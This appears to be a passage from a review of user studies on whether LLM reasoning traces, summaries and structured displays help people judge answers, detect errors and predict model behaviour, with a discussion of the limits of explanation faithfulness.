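*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the US law school entrance exam and a model to help answer them. The researchers chose questions on which their models scored 5 out of 10, so a participant who blindly followed the model would also score 5. Participants could ask the model as many follow-up questions as they liked.

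| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust the model more and find it more interesting and exciting to use, but didn't improve their scores. The 95% interval for the effect of a summary, calculated from the published spread of scores, is about −0.4 to +0.2 questions. The study therefore rules out a large average benefit on these questions, while Palod and colleagues' study was too small to rule one out. Both groups used GPT-5, so a difference between models can't explain the result.

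People with the full trace scored significantly lower, but the cause is less clear. This group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't show its full reasoning. The interface also hid the final answer behind a button until the trace had finished, and participants could continue without opening it. The lower scores could come from the length of the trace, the way this model writes or the extra step of opening the answer. Some participants found the traces a burden, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

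All three groups overestimated their scores by about two questions. The gap was largest for the group that saw the full trace (2.44 questions, compared with 1.74 for the answer alone), but only because that group scored lower while guessing almost exactly the same score as people who saw no reasoning. Within each group, people's estimates barely correlated with their actual scores (about 0.1 or less). People who feel sure they understood a problem after reading an explanation may therefore be no more likely to be right.

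People who found the interaction more appealing tended to overestimate themselves more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that these people took the smoothness of the text as a sign of their own competence. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary appeal independently, so they showed only a correlation between appeal and overestimation. They also recommend asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. About a fifth of the people with full traces, and 29% of those with summaries, reported working out an answer before comparing it with the model's. The researchers didn't test whether prompting everyone to do this would help.

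A single sentence can also change how readers respond to an explanation. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues gave 68 people answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Some of the explanations contained a deliberate error. One contained the false claim that Miami is in California, followed by the correct conclusion that it isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound explanations and 86% of those with flawed ones. The answer about Miami was right despite the bad explanation, so accepting it was not a mistake. Adding a statement that the model was certain raised acceptance to 96%, while adding a statement of hesitation lowered it to 84%. The researchers assigned these statements regardless of whether the explanation was sound, so people were responding to statements that gave no information about its soundness.

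### Understanding the trace and judging the answer

A better display can help people understand a trace without helping them judge the answer. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide DeepSeek-R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Their system, ReTrace, shows a one-sentence summary of each phase, which readers can expand to see the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks and the other along a timeline.

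Eighteen people used both ReTrace displays and plain text, with a different trace each time. Two researchers graded the participants' descriptions of the model's strategy from 0 to 2, without knowing which display each participant had used. The median grade was 1.5 with either ReTrace display and 1.0 with plain text. Participants also reported less effort with the block display, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the ReTrace displays to plain text. Some had not realised how much of a trace consisted of the model rechecking its work.

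Their judgements of the answers were no better. 17 of 18 judged the answer correctly with plain text and with the blocks, and 16 did with the timeline. But the questions were easy. One asked for the total number of hair clips somebody sold, given 48 in April and half as many in May. Nearly everyone could work out the answer without the trace, so there was almost no room for improvement. ReTrace might still help people judge harder answers, but we can't tell from this study.

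The study shows that readers can learn more about the recorded reasoning from a structured display, but Felder and colleagues do not claim that R1's traces reflect its computation.

### Why ratings cannot certify faithfulness

Readers can't tell from an explanation's text where it came from. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full traces. But V3 had written the one-sided arguments without access to R1's reasoning, so they could match R1's steps only by coincidence.

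The ratings were also closely tied to acceptance. People had accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, but only 35.6% of those whose traces they rated unhelpful. Their judgements were correct less often when they rated the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they rated it unhelpful (66.7%). People rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

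In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found an even clearer mismatch. They trained four small language models to answer questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. The training examples included R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or short traces that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

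They then asked 100 people to rate the texts, with 25 people for each type. R1's traces got the lowest ratings, averaging about 3.4 out of 5, and the algorithm's traces got the highest, between about 4.6 and 4.9. The algorithm's traces also rated highest for helping readers understand "why the model acted or concluded the way it did". The instructions described each text as an account of how the model had reached its answer, but no language model had produced the algorithm's traces.

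Two of the questions, meant to measure faithfulness, asked whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it agreed with the facts provided. A reader can answer both by checking whether the text is a good argument, so a sound argument unconnected to the model's reasoning would score well. People's preferences between proof formats have the same limit. Ratings are more informative when people compare a summary with its source, as they did for the ProofTeller summaries, but those ratings can show only that the summary is faithful to the record.

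### Finding errors and predicting behaviour

Tasks with known answers give better evidence of understanding than ratings do. In one such task, readers look for an error planted in the reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* tested 50 people with six formats, including a plain step-by-step trace, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. The researchers inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into each of 42 traces. Participants had to say whether something was wrong, identify the faulty step and choose the type of error.

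People preferred plans and subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors with plain step-by-step traces. With the preferred formats, they also reported errors in correct traces more often, and they showed high trust but little willingness to check. Choosing a format by preference alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for this task.

Readers of long traces may need a tool that follows an error through the steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a display that marks steps affected by earlier mistakes. In one case study, a subject expert with no background in AI examined a 97-step trace. She clicked on the final answer, followed the highlighted dependencies back and found the step where the error began. This shows that a person can trace an error with such a display, but not how often people would succeed.

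Researchers also test simulatability by changing a premise and asking readers to predict what the system will do. This test would expose the misleading explanation from Berman's imaginary bank, because a successful applicant would wrongly predict that they would still get the loan if their income were slightly higher.

For the drone monitor, suppose one reader knows only that the warning came from imbalance in flight, and another has been told that it came from a hot battery in flight. Both assume that the warning had no other ground. They predict what happens when one or two facts change:

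| Change | Monitor | Reader told of imbalance | Reader told of battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance becomes normal | Warning | No warning | Warning |
| Battery cools | Warning | Warning | No warning |
| Both changes | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Drone is on the ground | No warning | No warning | No warning |

Each reader gets three out of four predictions right, although only the explanation about imbalance is faithful to the log. The prediction task measures what readers know about the monitor's behaviour, and because the warning is overdetermined, neither explanation covers all of that behaviour. A researcher could test whether readers understand this particular run by telling them that the vibration sensor was broken and asking which logged step to distrust. The reader who knows about the imbalance can point to R1, but the other reader has been told nothing about vibration.

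Asking readers to predict the system's behaviour is more useful when the system is a language model, because its trace may omit what produced the answer. A researcher can show a reader only the model's written argument that the drone can keep flying, which doesn't mention the chief engineer's note, and ask whether removing the note would change the advice. A reader who trusts the trace will say no. If the model recommends landing in most of its attempts without the note, the trace has misled the reader about the computation, even if the reader understood every sentence. A fair test also needs a group that sees no explanation, since people can often guess a system's behaviour from common sense. It must include changes like removing the note, because a trace that omits an influence can mislead readers only about changes to that influence.
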